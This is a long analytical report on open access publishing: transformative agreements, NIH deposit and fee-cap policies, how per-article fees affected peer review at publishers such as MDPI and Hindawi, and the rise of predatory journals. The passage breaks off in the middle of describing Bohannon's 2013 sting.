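Under Plan S, a 2018 policy, a group of mostly European funders would stop paying hybrid fees unless a transformative agreement covered them, and would support such agreements only until the end of 2024. In theory, libraries would shift their subscription money to paying for publishing, contract by contract, until a journal had so few paywalled papers left that its publisher could drop subscriptions. The funders also considered capping fees at €2,000. According to *Investigating potential APC caps on NIH-funded articles* (Schares, 2026), critics saw a cap as interference with authors' choice of journal, and the funders dropped the idea before the plan took effect in 2021.

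Few subscription journals switched to full open access. The Plan S funders enrolled 2,326 of these journals in a program with yearly open-access targets. In 2023 the funders reported that 26 of the enrolled journals, or 1%, had switched, while 68% had missed their targets. Jisc, which negotiates journal contracts for British universities, calculated in 2024 that at the pace of previous years, the five largest publishers would need at least 70 years to convert the journals in its agreements.

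Publishers have little reason to hurry to make hybrid journals fully open access. A hybrid journal can earn money from readers in countries without agreements and from authors in countries with them, and converting would end the income from readers. Hybrid journals can also charge authors more. In the journals Schares examined, which publish most research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the average fee was $4,569 for hybrid journals and $3,228 for gold journals, even though subscriptions already pay part of a hybrid journal's costs. Schares attributes the higher fees to prestige, because hybrid journals tend to be older and better known. Annual hybrid fees grew more than fivefold between 2019 and 2025, as the previous section described.

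Libraries find transformative agreements harder to leave than plain subscriptions, because cancelling upsets not only their readers but also their authors, who suddenly face fees of several thousand dollars. Libraries with limited staff negotiate first with the publishers that handle most of their researchers' papers, so smaller publishers have to wait or go without an agreement.

This should favor the largest companies, and the available figures are consistent with that, though they measure different things. In 2002 the Office of Fair Trading found that the six largest publishers produced 44% of articles in rated journals. By 2013, according to Vincent Larivière and colleagues, the five largest published more than half of all papers. Five companies took 87% of the 2025 fees in Matthias and colleagues' study, but the study covers only 14 mostly large publishers, so this is not a share of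 the whole market. Two of the five, MDPI and Frontiers, have never relied on subscriptions. Author fees let new competitors grow large, as Velterop had hoped, but they did not displace the old ones.

The older publishers did not become less profitable either. The division of RELX that includes Elsevier had an operating margin of 38.1% in 2025 (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *The NIH tried to make research more accessible*). In 2004, Wellcome had complained of margins of up to 40%.

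The designers of transformative agreements correctly predicted that more papers would become free to read, but they were wrong about the timing by decades. They were also wrong about the mechanism, because they expected publishers to treat the agreements as a step towards full open access, when the agreements paid publishers more than full open access would. Harnad's "long, long wait" was a better forecast of what the gold route would deliver.

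### Harnad's alternative meets the publishers

Since July 1, 2025, the NIH has required the researchers it funds to put the accepted version of each paper in PubMed Central, its public archive, for release on the day the journal publishes it. An earlier rule allowed a delay of up to a year. The new rule is close to what Harnad asked for, though he preferred university repositories to a central one. In principle, it costs authors nothing.

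Rock-Torcivia reports that the publishers of *Science* and of the JAMA journals let authors deposit their papers for free, as do Sage, AIP Publishing and Mary Ann Liebert. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, which together publish more than 7,500 journals, kept embargoes of six to 12 months at some of them. To comply, authors in the journals with embargoes must usually pay for open access, at almost $5,000 to almost $13,000 a paper.

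Harnad did not expect this. In July 2004 he pointed out that all 1,800 or so Elsevier journals allowed self-archiving, so authors could make about 200,000 articles a year free "overnight". He assumed the permission would last, but it cost Elsevier little only while few authors used it, and a mandate would make many more do so. The committee had "little doubt" that Elsevier had timed the new policy to pre-empt its report, and noted serious constraints in the terms. Harnad was right that a funder can change what its own researchers do, and the side effect he predicted did occur at some nonprofit publishers. The largest companies moved in the opposite direction, because making self-archiving compulsory gave them a reason to stop allowing it.

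The new fees could cost researchers $104 million a year, according to an analysis that Twenter (2026) covered in *NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds*. Early-career investigators and academic medical centers would be most affected. The total is about 0.3% of the $35 billion the NIH awarded to outside researchers in fiscal 2024, and averages about $915 for each of the roughly 113,600 NIH-funded articles from 2025. But if the fee were $5,000 a paper, most authors would pay nothing, because $104 million would cover about 21,000 papers, fewer than one in five.

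NIH guidance makes things harder for those who do pay, because grants may not cover a charge that a publisher imposes only on papers subject to the policy. Ryus, King and Melnick (2026) warn in *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy* that the rule widens access for readers but risks creating new barriers for researchers who cannot afford to publish. Some researchers have started to push back by refusing to do unpaid peer review. Rock-Torcivia quotes Elizabeth Selvin, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins, who declined to review a paper for *Nature* because of its publisher's fees.

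The $104 million forecast is better than most forecasts from 2004 because it specifies a sum, a period and the people who will pay. It will still be hard to score, because many NIH-funded authors paid for open access before the rule, and someone would have to decide how many of the fees in 2026 were due to the rule.

### What a limit on fees would do

A week after the deposit rule took effect, the NIH announced that it would limit how much grant money researchers could spend on publishing. It argued that the public was paying several times over, and cited one publishing group that reportedly received more than $2 million a year in subscriptions from the agency, plus tens of millions in fees.

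The agency then asked for comments on five options, which Matinkhah describes in *NIH Proposes New Limits on Allowable Publication Costs*. One was to pay no publication costs. Another was to pay at most $2,000 per paper, and a third raised that limit to $3,000 if the journal paid its reviewers and published their reviews. The other two limited a grant's total publishing costs to 0.8% of its direct costs or $20,000, whichever was higher, and one of them also capped the cost per paper at $6,000.

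The NIH had found that the median fee among US journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals was $2,040, which makes $2,000 look like a normal price. That median counts each journal once, however many papers it publishes, and it omits hybrid journals. The agency's own grants pointed to an average of $2,565 to $3,104 per publication. Schares checked the limits against 91,467 NIH-funded papers from 2025, in the 1,582 journals that published at least 15 of them:

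| Limit per paper | Journals with a fee at or below it | NIH-funded papers in those journals |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| $4,000 | 54.3% | 50.0% |
| $6,000 | 92.3% | 89.0% |

A limit of this kind applies only to what the grant pays, so publishers can still charge what they like. *Nature Communications*, which published more NIH-funded papers than any other journal in the data, charges $6,990. Under a $2,000 limit, its authors would have to find the other $4,990 elsewhere.

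The limit could therefore partly fill a gap in Velterop's argument by giving authors a reason to care about the price. If the grant covers only $2,000, a biologist who chooses a $3,500 journal over a $2,000 one has to raise the other $1,500 herself, so some biologists would choose the cheaper journal.

Schares expects many researchers to find a way around the limit. Those at a university with a transformative agreement can publish under the agreement and would not notice the limit. The burden would fall on researchers whose universities have no such agreement, and universities that have one would have another reason to keep it. The agency would spend less on fees, while libraries would spend more, mostly with publishers large enough to have agreements. This forecast deserves a good deal of weight because it specifies who would be affected and how, and because it matches how British and European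 universities behaved when funders restricted hybrid fees.

Schares and several commenters also predict that publishers with fees below the limit would raise them to whatever the NIH would pay. Based on his data, this seems to depend on the level of the limit. Fewer than 6% of the journals charge $2,000 or less, so few could raise their fees under a $2,000 limit, but more than half could under a $4,000 limit. A publisher would also have to consider authors without NIH funding, who would face the higher fee too. Even at *Nature Communications*, only about a fifth of the papers acknowledge NIH funding. Anyone can test the forecast by comparing price lists from before and after the limit takes effect.

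Researchers worried more about their careers. Many who responded to the agency said a limit on publishing fees could shut some scientists out of prestigious journals and hurt their chances of getting a job or a grant, according to a news story excerpted in SEJ's *Proposed NIH caps open access publishing fees roil scientific community*. For authors at journals that allow immediate deposit only for a fee, a limit would also conflict with the agency's own rule requiring immediate deposit.

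The NIH planned to cap the author fees it pays from January 1, 2026, but by June it had not settled on an amount. Two other funders will provide evidence sooner. The Gates Foundation stopped paying author fees in January 2025 and requires a preprint instead, and the Swiss National Science Foundation will pay at most 3,500 francs per paper from 2027.

On May 29, 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget published a stricter draft rule, which would bar author fees from all federal grants unless a law required them or an agency approved them case by case. Authors Alliance's *Grant Accounting as Publishing Policy* (2026) points out that the rule's effect depends mostly on what "case by case" means. If an agency could approve fees once, in the grant's budget, little would change, but requiring approval for each paper would amount to a ban. The rule might also keep universities from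 counting transformative agreements among the overhead costs that federal grants help cover, which would close the detour Schares describes. Experts quoted by Library Learning Space (2026) doubted that the plan would reduce publishing costs much.

Congress has blocked the rule until December 11, 2026. In *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, AIBS, a federation of biology organizations, warns that some agencies are meanwhile writing parts of the rule into their own policies. On December 3, NIH announced that it would soon propose requiring the researchers it funds to post preprints. Readers would then have a free version of each study that no publisher could embargo, but it would not have been peer reviewed.

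## Did payment per article weaken peer review?

A subscription journal loses no immediate income when it rejects a paper, because libraries have already paid for the year. A journal that charges authors on acceptance loses the fee when it rejects a paper, but still has to pay for the review. In 2004, several witnesses who doubted the author-pays model thought this difference would lower standards.

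### What the skeptics expected

Elsevier made the argument most directly, in *Elsevier's comments on evolutions in scientific, technical and medical publishing*. Because revenue would depend on the number of articles, it wrote, open access publishers would "continually be under pressure to increase output, potentially at the expense of quality". It predicted that they would reject fewer manuscripts and publish some papers that were weak or served a commercial interest. But it thought open access was too new for anyone to know whether fraud would become more or less common.

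In its evidence to the parliamentary inquiry, the Royal Society (2004) reported that good journals rejected 65 to 70% of the papers they received, and that managing peer review took up 42% of its own publishing staff costs. At that rejection rate, a journal reviews about three manuscripts for each one it can charge for. The society was sure that publishers would feel pressure to accept more papers, but said "it is not clear whether publishers will give in to this pressure". It did not expect fraud to increase as long as peer review stayed rigorous. It worried more about journals that would post papers first and invite comments afterwards.

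The large publishers also described a different mechanism at their hearing in March. According to Mantell, they argued that few scientists could afford what a top journal would have to charge, so these journals would be forced to take weaker papers or favor richer authors. They warned of "the end of peer review", according to a newspaper report excerpted by Open Access News (2004). Standards would fall at the most selective journals because they ran short of money, rather than wherever a publisher saw room to grow, as in Elsevier's version.

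According to the conclusions that Suber circulated, the House of Commons committee thought selective journals would gain nothing by relaxing peer review, because they depend on their reputation. It worried that "lower quality journals" might drop their standards to make a profit. This was the most useful of the warnings because it identified which journals to watch.

### The remedy that few journals adopted

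As a remedy, the committee also strongly recommended charging authors when they submit a paper as well as when the journal accepts it. Wellcome's consultants had worked out an example in which a journal reviews eight papers for each one it accepts and charges $175 per submission. The journal collects $1,400 in submission fees for every published paper, so it needs only another $550 from the successful author to reach the $1,950 that the consultants thought a paper would cost.

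Suppose such a journal receives 800 manuscripts a year and publishes 100 of them, earning $195,000 under either system. If it relaxes its standards and publishes 200, its income doubles to $390,000 when it charges only on acceptance. With submission fees, its income rises to $250,000, and the extra $55,000 has to cover editing and hosting another 100 papers. Each additional acceptance brings in 72% less than it would if the journal charged only on acceptance, so the journal has a much weaker incentive to relax its standards.

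Submission fees are fairly common in economics and finance, but most open access publishers never introduced them. One likely reason is that no journal wants to go first. An author with a one-in-eight chance of acceptance will probably pay $175 for a rejection, and three rejections would cost her $525. A rival journal without the fee charges her only if it accepts her paper. Funders and libraries also prefer to pay for published papers, which they can count and make free to read, and transformative agreements are usually priced on that basis.

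A submission fee would also help least at less selective journals, where the committee thought the risk was greatest. A journal that accepts 60% of its manuscripts reviews only 1.7 for each paper it publishes, so a $175 submission fee raises about $290 per published paper. The journal would still earn the other $1,660 only by accepting the paper. The fee would help most at very selective journals, which already had a reason not to lower their standards because doing so would hurt their reputation.

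### Journals that stopped judging importance

The first big change in what fee-funded journals accepted was deliberate. In 2006 PLOS launched PLOS ONE, whose reviewers ask whether a study's methods are sound and its conclusions follow, but not whether the result is important. By 2013 it was publishing more than 31,000 papers a year, and its fees helped pay for the publisher's selective journals. This subsidy supports one thing Richard Charkin of Macmillan had told the committee, that a very selective journal would struggle to survive on reasonable author fees alone.

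Whether PLOS ONE lowered standards depends on which standard one means. Selective journals reject many papers that are correct but narrow or dull. Authors then send these papers elsewhere, and another set of unpaid reviewers reads them. A journal that accepts such papers the first time saves work and adds no errors to the literature. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of quality for this kind of journal, though the 2004 skeptics used it as one.

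PLOS's output also fell by 23% between 2016 and 2022, and its reviewing became slower, which is not what we would expect from a publisher under constant pressure to expand. In *Reading the Leaves of Publishing Speed*, Petrou (2025), an analyst who used to work on Springer Nature's open access journals, calculated that PLOS ONE took 157 days to accept a paper in 2020 and 221 days in January 2023. He suspects that a surge of submissions during the pandemic overwhelmed its staff. Slower reviewing is not necessarily more careful, but PLOS was not rushing papers through to collect the fees.

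### Special issues and the growth in papers

Three for-profit publishers, MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi, found they could grow faster through special issues. A special issue is a set of papers on one theme that a journal invites instead of waiting for submissions. According to *Scientific publishing under strain*, an article from the French agricultural research institute INRAE, special issues often highlighted work from a symposium or a pressing topic, but journals now use them to recruit guest editors. A guest editor is usually an academic who works for free and knows many potential contributors. For a publisher that earns a fee on every paper, each new guest editor brings in revenue and takes over some of the editing.

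In *The strain on scientific publishing* (2024), Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues counted articles in journals listed by both Scopus and Web of Science, the two main indexes of research literature. They also collected submission dates, acceptance dates and special issue labels from publishers' websites and data files. Journals in both indexes published about 1.92 million articles in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, an increase of 47%, while the number of new PhDs grew much more slowly.

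| Publisher | Main source of income | Articles in 2022 | Growth since 2016 | Share in special issues | Days from submission to acceptance | Rejection rate (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPI | Author fees | 264,000 | +1,080% | 88% | 37 | 40% (−8) |
| Frontiers | Author fees | 114,000 | +675% | 69% | 72 | 48% (+14) |
| Hindawi | Author fees | 39,000 | +139% | 62% | 83 | 74% (+3, since 2020) |
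| BMC | Author fees | 44,000 | +73% | 10% | 162 | n/a |
| PLOS | Author fees | 19,000 | −23% | 1% | 198 | 59% (−4) |
| Elsevier | Mixed | 498,000 | +41% | n/a | 134 | 71% (+5, since 2018) |
| Springer | Mixed | 251,000 | +52% | 3% | 157 | n/a |
| Wiley | Mixed | 237,000 | +36% | 5% | 145 | n/a |

MDPI accounted for about 27% of the increase in annual output, or 240,000 papers, and Frontiers for another 11%. Special issues began growing rapidly at MDPI in 2016, at Frontiers in 2019 and at Hindawi in 2020. *What is wrong with MDPI* (2024) cites an earlier analysis by the economist Paolo Crosetto, one of Hanson's co-authors, who found that MDPI's special issue papers had increased 7.5-fold by 2020 while its time to acceptance had halved.

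Speed alone does not prove that reviewers were careless. Crosetto counted MDPI's quick turnaround as an asset, and Petrou argues that manuscripts everywhere sit too long in people's inboxes. Hanson and colleagues were more troubled by how uniform the times had become. A reviewer may ask one author to reword a paragraph and another to run a new experiment, which takes much longer with mice than with fruit flies. Careful review should therefore produce a wide spread of times, both within a journal and between fields. The spread narrowed at all three publishers as special issues grew, and it was narrowest at MDPI.

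The rejection rates fit the 2004 forecast less well. Elsevier expected publishers that depend on fees to reject fewer papers, while the Royal Society predicted only that they would face pressure to do so. MDPI's rejection rate did fall, but Frontiers' was much higher in 2022 than in 2016. Hanson and colleagues found no general link between a publisher's growth and its rejection rate. Publishers define rejection differently, so trends within one publisher are more informative than comparisons between publishers. The clearest sign of looser standards is that, within both MDPI and Hindawi, journals with a larger share of special issue papers had lower rejection rates.

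A journal's high rejection rate can also hide how much its publisher accepts overall. Many large publishers offer to transfer a rejected manuscript to another of their journals. If the second journal accepts it, the publisher has recorded a rejection and still earned a fee. Hanson (2024) argued in a conference poster that Elsevier and Nature's growing families of branded journals allow them to accept more papers overall while continuing to look selective. The 2004 forecasts addressed how a single journal would behave and didn't account for what a company could do with several hundred journals.

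### What went wrong at Hindawi

Hindawi, founded in Cairo in 1997, was one of the first commercial publishers to move all its journals to author fees. Wiley bought it in 2021. By then, paper mills, which sell fabricated papers or places on their author lists, had found that special issues were an easy way to get papers published. A special issue's guest editor chooses the reviewers and recommends what to accept, so a mill that controls or deceives the guest editor can get its own papers accepted.

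Petrou shows that Hindawi's own records contained a warning sign. Until 2019, its special issue papers cleared review about a week faster than regular ones, which is reasonable for invited work. By the second quarter of 2020 the gap was 38 days, and in 2022 special issue papers took 67 days, compared with 123 for regular papers. The gap had widened two full years before anyone at the company raised concerns and began an investigation, though Wiley and Hindawi said paper mills had caught them off guard.

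Wiley eventually retracted more than 11,000 Hindawi papers. In March 2023 Web of Science removed 19 Hindawi journals from its index, so they lost their impact factors and much of their appeal to authors. It also dropped one of MDPI's largest journals. Wiley paused the special issues, told investors to expect $35 million to $40 million less revenue in one year, and decided to retire the Hindawi name. At an average fee of $2,000, the retracted papers would have brought in about $22 million, less than the revenue Wiley expected to lose.

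Hindawi reported rejecting 74% of submissions in 2022, a higher rate than the Royal Society had thought normal for a good journal. A publisher that receives enough fake papers can reject three quarters of its submissions and still publish thousands of fakes. Anyone using the rejection rate to monitor the risk Elsevier described would have thought Hindawi was one of the safer publishers.

The episode supports a milder version of Elsevier's mechanism. There is no good evidence that managers at Hindawi or Wiley knowingly lowered the bar to collect more fees. But their program was growing quickly and bringing in money, so they had little reason to ask why its papers moved so fast. Payment per article may do more to discourage a publisher from checking papers than to make it accept papers it knows are bad.

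Other publishers took notice. Petrou found that Frontiers in Oncology took 77 days to accept papers in July 2022 and close to 120 by late 2024. Its output fell by 52%, from about 7,650 papers in 2022 to 3,700 in 2024, which clearly reduced its fee income. He infers that the publisher added checks, although he has no inside information. Growth has also slowed across both of the big special issue publishers, MDPI and Frontiers. According to Hanson and colleagues' figures, output rose by about 51% a year at MDPI and 41% at Frontiers from 2016 to 2022. The 2026 fee study by Matthias and colleagues implies that the number of fee-bearing papers rose by about 16% a year at MDPI and 17% at Frontiers from 2019 to 2025. The studies count slightly different things, but both include the rapid growth from 2019 to 2022, so most of the slowdown must have come after 2022.

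Concern for reputation restrained these publishers too, although the committee had expected it to protect only the top of the market. But it did so only after the damage was public, and largely because an index could take away the impact factors their authors were paying for.

### Organized fraud

Paper mills also targeted publishers other than Hindawi. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Byrne and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of coordinated cheating in retraction records, in lists of which editor handled which paper, and in images that appear in more than one article. They estimated that the number of suspected paper mill papers doubles every 18 months, while the number of all papers doubles every 15 years, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Sophisticated global networks’ undermining science, finds study*. Suspected paper mill papers are therefore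 growing by about 59% a year, compared with 5% for all papers. The estimate covers only papers that somebody has flagged, so part of the increase may come from more people looking for them. But Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025) reported that fake papers are also increasing faster than efforts to deal with them.

In a blog post about the study, *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, Richardson (2025) lists as its first finding that some editors collude with authors to publish problematic articles in bulk. At PLOS ONE, 0.25% of the editors handled 30.2% of the articles the journal later retracted, according to a summary of the study on daily.dev. These editors are outside academics whom PLOS does not pay by the paper, so whatever they gained was not a share of the publisher's income.

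Fees may still help the mills indirectly. Mills work in batches and need journals that can take many papers quickly. The New York Times (2025) described networks of thousands of papers with duplicated images. Papers in the same cluster tended to come out within a short period, often from a single publisher. A journal that earns a fee on every paper has good reason to accept a batch like that, while a subscription journal with a fixed number of pages has trouble fitting it in. But Richardson and colleagues also found suspicious patterns in conference proceedings from IEEE, an engineering society that sells much of its content by subscription.

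### Was it the fees?

Career pressure is the main rival explanation. Researchers everywhere need publications to get jobs and promotions, and for years many Chinese universities also paid cash bonuses for papers in indexed journals. Two thirds of the papers in Frontiers in Oncology in 2022 came from China, and Petrou estimates that about 2% of cancer papers by Chinese authors are eventually retracted. Complaints about too many papers are older than author fees. *We've got issues* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides for a talk, traces them to a March 1981 article in *Science* and earlier.

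Career pressure explains why so many researchers wanted to publish, and why some were willing to buy a fake paper, but not why the papers went to some publishers rather than others. Researchers could have submitted to Elsevier, PLOS or MDPI, but MDPI grew twelvefold while PLOS shrank. The reason for that difference has to lie with the publishers, some of which set out to meet the demand while others did not.

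Fees explain only part of that difference. BMC and PLOS also depend on fees, and Hanson and colleagues point out that both look fairly normal on their measures. They conclude that the strain "is not strictly tied to any one publisher business model". Elsevier, Springer and Wiley together added about a third of the extra papers, not much less than MDPI and Frontiers. That comparison is imperfect, though, because the older companies were also moving into author fees during those years, and some of Elsevier's growth came from journals that are paid by the article.

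Subscription publishers also had a reason to publish more papers. In its 2004 submission, Elsevier reported raising prices for British universities by 6% a year and gave the growth of the literature, about 3% a year, as one of the causes. Hanson and colleagues cite research in which publishers used their growing output to negotiate higher subscription fees. But a library pays more only when it renews its contract, and only if it has the money, whereas a publisher that charges authors collects a fee for each paper. None of the subscription or mixed publishers for which Hanson and colleagues had data came to depend on special issues, and all three companies that did relied on author fees for their income. The most reasonable conclusion is that payment per article makes relying on special issues profitable but doesn't force any publisher to do it.

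Subscription journals had fraud too. In 2017 Springer retracted 107 papers from *Tumor Biology*, which it had run as a subscription journal, because the authors or their agents had faked the peer reviews. Elsevier had told the committee that fraud under the existing system was rare enough to be of minimal concern. That was probably too confident even then, since few people were looking for it. Hindawi retracted about a hundred times as many papers, but from hundreds of journals rather than one, and after the paper mill business had grown for several more years. We therefore can't tell from the two numbers how much of the difference was due to fees.

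Defenders of fee-charging journals have often relied on citation studies. In 2012 Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon found that subscription journals received about 30% more citations per article than open access ones. Most of the gap disappeared when they compared journals of similar age, field and country, and among open access journals, those with fees received more citations than those without. This is good evidence that fees had not ruined the average journal by 2012. However, the study predates the special issue boom, and it concerns averages, while the committee warned about the weaker end of the market.

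Citations have also become a less reliable measure since then. Hanson and colleagues divided each journal's average citations by a second score that limits how much credit a journal can get from any single source. A high ratio means the citations come from a narrow circle. The overall ratio in 2022 was 3.3, and MDPI's was 5.4, the highest of the ten publishers. In a 2021 analysis, MDPI found that about 29% of the citations to its journals came from other MDPI journals. Anyone using citations to compare the quality of fee and no-fee journals now would need to correct for this.

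### How the warnings hold up

The skeptics were right about the direction of the effect for some publishers and wrong for others. Nobody predicted its size, so we can't score them on that. They gave no dates either, but they wrote as if the pressure would show as soon as journals began to charge, and it took about fifteen years to do serious harm. The two main open access publishers of 2004, BMC and PLOS, had to prove that their journals were respectable, so they had to be careful. A journal also needs several years to get an impact factor, and until it has one there is little point in publishing large numbers of special issues.

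Elsevier correctly identified the incentive that still best explains why certain publishers expanded as they did. It considered the possibility that a publisher would lower its own threshold for accepting papers, but not that it would hand the decision to thousands of guest editors, or that outsiders would organize to exploit those editors. The Royal Society came close to anticipating this when it made its forecast about fraud conditional on rigorous review, though it was more worried about open comment on unreviewed papers. The publishers' other mechanism, in which high costs force the top journals to lower their standards, remains largely untested because *Nature* kept its subscriptions.

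The committee did best on which journals would be at risk, but "lower quality" describes them only loosely. Many of the Hindawi titles had impact factors and a place in the main indexes, which is why paper mills wanted them. (Journals that barely pretended to review papers were a separate development, with its own set of forecasts.)

None of the witnesses seems to have foreseen that the subscription publishers would adopt payment per article themselves. Wiley, which took over its fellow witness Blackwell in 2007, bought Hindawi in 2021, when Hindawi's special issue papers were already moving through review suspiciously fast. Nature's publisher launched *Scientific Reports*, a soundness-only journal modeled on PLOS ONE, in 2011, and for a time owned a majority of Frontiers. Elsevier started a similar journal, *Heliyon*, in 2015, and Web of Science put *Heliyon* on hold in 2024 while examining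 the quality of its papers. By then Elsevier, which had forecast what "Open Access publishers" would do under pressure to increase output, was one of the largest of them.

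## Did anyone foresee predatory journals?

A predatory journal charges authors fees while providing little or none of the peer review it advertises. Most skeptics of open access predicted a different problem, that existing journals would accept weaker papers once each acceptance brought in money. Skeptics are often credited with predicting predatory journals, but most of those journals were new and had no earlier standards to relax. Someone could foresee lower standards at existing journals without foreseeing the new predatory ones, so the two predictions should be scored separately.

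### What people expected in 2004

The first prediction, examined in the previous section, was common. A Blackwell representative told the House of Commons committee that subscriptions encourage journals to reject papers, and Harold Varmus, a founder of PLOS, called this argument "rubbish" (McCabe and Snyder, 2004, *A Model of Academic Journal Quality with Applications to Open-Access Journals*). In April 2005, Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, thought an open access journal in financial trouble might loosen its standards (Open Access News, 2005).

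Jim Thornton, who edited an obstetrics journal, compared author payment to a "vanity press", a company that prints any book if the author pays (editorial summarized in *Another editor skeptical of OA*, Open Access News, June 2004). This comparison is closer to the second prediction, because a vanity press has no standards to lower. But Thornton was criticizing a business model, not predicting that anyone would start such a company.

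The committee itself appears to have made the earliest clear version of the second prediction. In its July 2004 report, in a passage that McCabe and Snyder reproduce, it saw a risk that parts of the market would produce journals quickly, in high volume and with less quality control, and still make a profit. Their customers would be academics "for whom reputation and impact were less important factors than publication itself". The committee did not say when this would happen or on what scale, and it expected weaker quality control rather than none. Still, six years before anyone published a list of such journals, it had described the product, the buyers and why the business would be profitable.

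The economists McCabe and Snyder reached a related result with a formal model in which editors recognize every good paper but miss some of the bad ones. Suppose half of all submissions are good. An editor who catches 90% of the bad papers accepts 55% of submissions, and 91% of what the journal prints is good. An editor who catches none accepts everything, so only half of what the journal prints is good. Readers prefer the first editor, but authors, who in the model don't know how good their own papers are, prefer the second. To maximize profit, a careful journal should therefore charge readers more and authors less than a careless one does. The model implies that, among profit-seeking journals, the less careful ones would be more likely to drop subscriptions.

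The model could not produce a completely sham journal, though. It made an author's benefit proportional to the number of readers, so a journal that nobody reads could not charge authors anything. The model left out authors whose employers count papers without reading them.

In *The devil you don't know* (August 2004), the publishing consultant Joseph Esposito observed that authors want to be published more than readers want to read them, and concluded that upstart companies would make a good living by selling recognition to authors. But he imagined them selling blogging software and tools to attract readers, not counterfeit journals. He also thought that readers would quickly recognize and dismiss any quackery published without review.

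Several advocates expected the reverse of what happened. In February 2004 Chuck Hamaker, a librarian, argued that authors who had to pay would send their best work to the most prestigious journals, so there "shouldn't be many" second- or third-tier open access journals. Harnad replied that such detailed predictions were premature. In *Peter Suber's predictions for 2004*, Suber listed the claim that fees corrupt peer review among the main objections he expected to hear that year, and called all of them "answerable".

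The committee also asked its witnesses about fraud and malpractice. Velterop, answering for BioMed Central, said open access would have little effect on most scientific fraud but would help to expose it, especially plagiarism, because anyone could read the full text of a paper and compare it with others. Free texts have helped volunteers find copied passages and images. But since 2008 many publishers have also caught plagiarism by pooling their papers, including paywalled ones, in a database that software can search. More importantly, Velterop considered only fraud by authors and overlooked that publishers could commit fraud too, by selling peer review that never takes place.

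### The first warnings came after the first journals

By 2007 people were describing these journals rather than predicting them. In May an academic wrote to Harnad about a "plethora of vanity press journals" in his discipline, and said a recent job candidate had used them to fill out his résumé. Harnad (2007) replied in *Vanity Press Journals* that such outlets had always existed at the bottom of the hierarchy, and that evaluators looked at a journal's standards instead of just counting papers. The letter suggested that evaluators did not always do this, at least at less prestigious universities.

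Bentham Science Publishers brought the problem to wider attention. In April 2007 it announced that it would launch 300 open access journals by the end of the year, a target it later cut to 200. BioMed Central had taken eight years to build up 185. According to *The Open Access Interviews* (Poynder, 2008), Bentham sent mass emails inviting psychologists to write about ornithology and pay a fee of $600 to $900 to be published. Gunther Eysenbach, a health researcher in Toronto, had received 11 of these invitations when he complained on his blog in March 2008. In one of his posts, he warned of "black sheep" among open access publishers.

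Eysenbach raised the alarm early, but this wasn't a forecast, because the companies were already trading. He was himself an advocate of open access and had founded an open access journal. Other early critics were advocates too. A self-described PLOS insider, for example, wrote *For sake Bentham Open Journals leave me alone* (2009). Advocates had a reason to speak up that subscription publishers lacked, because disreputable companies were giving open access a bad name.

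Some of the accusations were doubtful. Eysenbach wrote that Dove Medical Press published "vanity journals". But Open Access News' *Richard Poynder interviews the publisher of Dove Medical Press* (2008) reported that Poynder, a journalist, had found no reason to think the company unscrupulous after interviewing its publisher. Five years later, a Dove journal accepted a deliberately worthless paper, and a trade association expelled the company. The association later readmitted Dove, and Taylor & Francis then bought it.

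Two forecasts from these years can be checked against what happened. In *The Dot-Gold Rush*, Harnad (2008) described a "growing epidemic" of companies that launched large numbers of journals with little experience or peer review. He predicted that they "will all fail, in short order", because researchers needed access to established journals, not more new ones. He was right about what researchers needed, but his forecast failed because the companies did not depend on readers.

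Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard and an open access advocate, did better in *Is open access publishing a vanity publishing industry* (2009). He accepted that vanity journals exist but thought they were unlikely to dominate the market, because authors pay for a journal's reputation. Among open access journals with fees and impact factors, he found a correlation of 0.70 between the fee and a measure of citations per article. Vanity publishing would have produced a negative correlation. But the test provided little evidence about sham journals, because most of them have no impact factor and so were not in his data. Shieber correctly expected the worst journals to "publish anything for a low fee". He also called them "benign", since they cost nobody but the gullible authors who used them.

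### Beall's list

Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, began collecting the names of such publishers in 2008 after a run of spam emails, and published his first list in 2010. He coined the term "predatory" for publishers that "unprofessionally exploit the author-pays model". He told Poynder (2012) that 30% of his working time was set aside for research. By July 2012 he had listed 111 publishers and 38 independent journals. His January counts show how quickly the list grew.

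| January | Publishers listed |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 18 |
| 2012 | 23 |
| 2013 | 225 |
| 2014 | 477 |
| 2015 | 693 |
| 2016 | 923 |
| 2017 | 1,155 |

Some of the growth came from more searching and more tips from readers, but new publishers were also very cheap to start. "All you need is a website and the money starts rolling in," Beall told University Affairs in *Beware! Academics are getting reeled in by scam journals*. A swindler who started a subscription journal would have to persuade librarians to buy it every year, whereas one who charges author fees needs a few dozen authors, who don't know one another and may each deal with him only once.

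Beall later made a much broader forecast. In a 2013 essay, he argued that open access was an anti-corporate movement whose author-pays journals were corrupting scholarly communication as a whole. In 2017, he called predatory publishers the biggest threat to science since the Inquisition. He also expected authors' money to increasingly influence what the top journals published, according to Research Information's *Predatory practices pose problems for new publishing models*.

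Michael Eisen, another founder of PLOS, replied that blaming open access for the scams was like blaming newspapers for people who sell fake magazine subscriptions door to door. Bollier's *Did Commercial Journals Use the NYT to Smear Open Access?* called it absurd to hold PLOS responsible. Eisen's comparison works for authors whom a journal deceived, but less well for those who got what they wanted. But Beall made his forecast as if open access always meant fees. About 70% of the journals in the main open access directory charged none in 2017, as a reader responding to Poynder pointed out. The top of the market has not collapsed either.

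### A fake paper and a disputed count

John Bohannon, a correspondent for *Science*, ran the best-known test. Between January and August 2013, he sent versions of a fake paper to 304 journals that charged authors fees. He chose the journals from Beall's list and the Directory of Open Access Journals. Each version reported that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. A competent reviewer should have rejected it quickly, because the text claimed that larger doses worked better but the graph did not show this.

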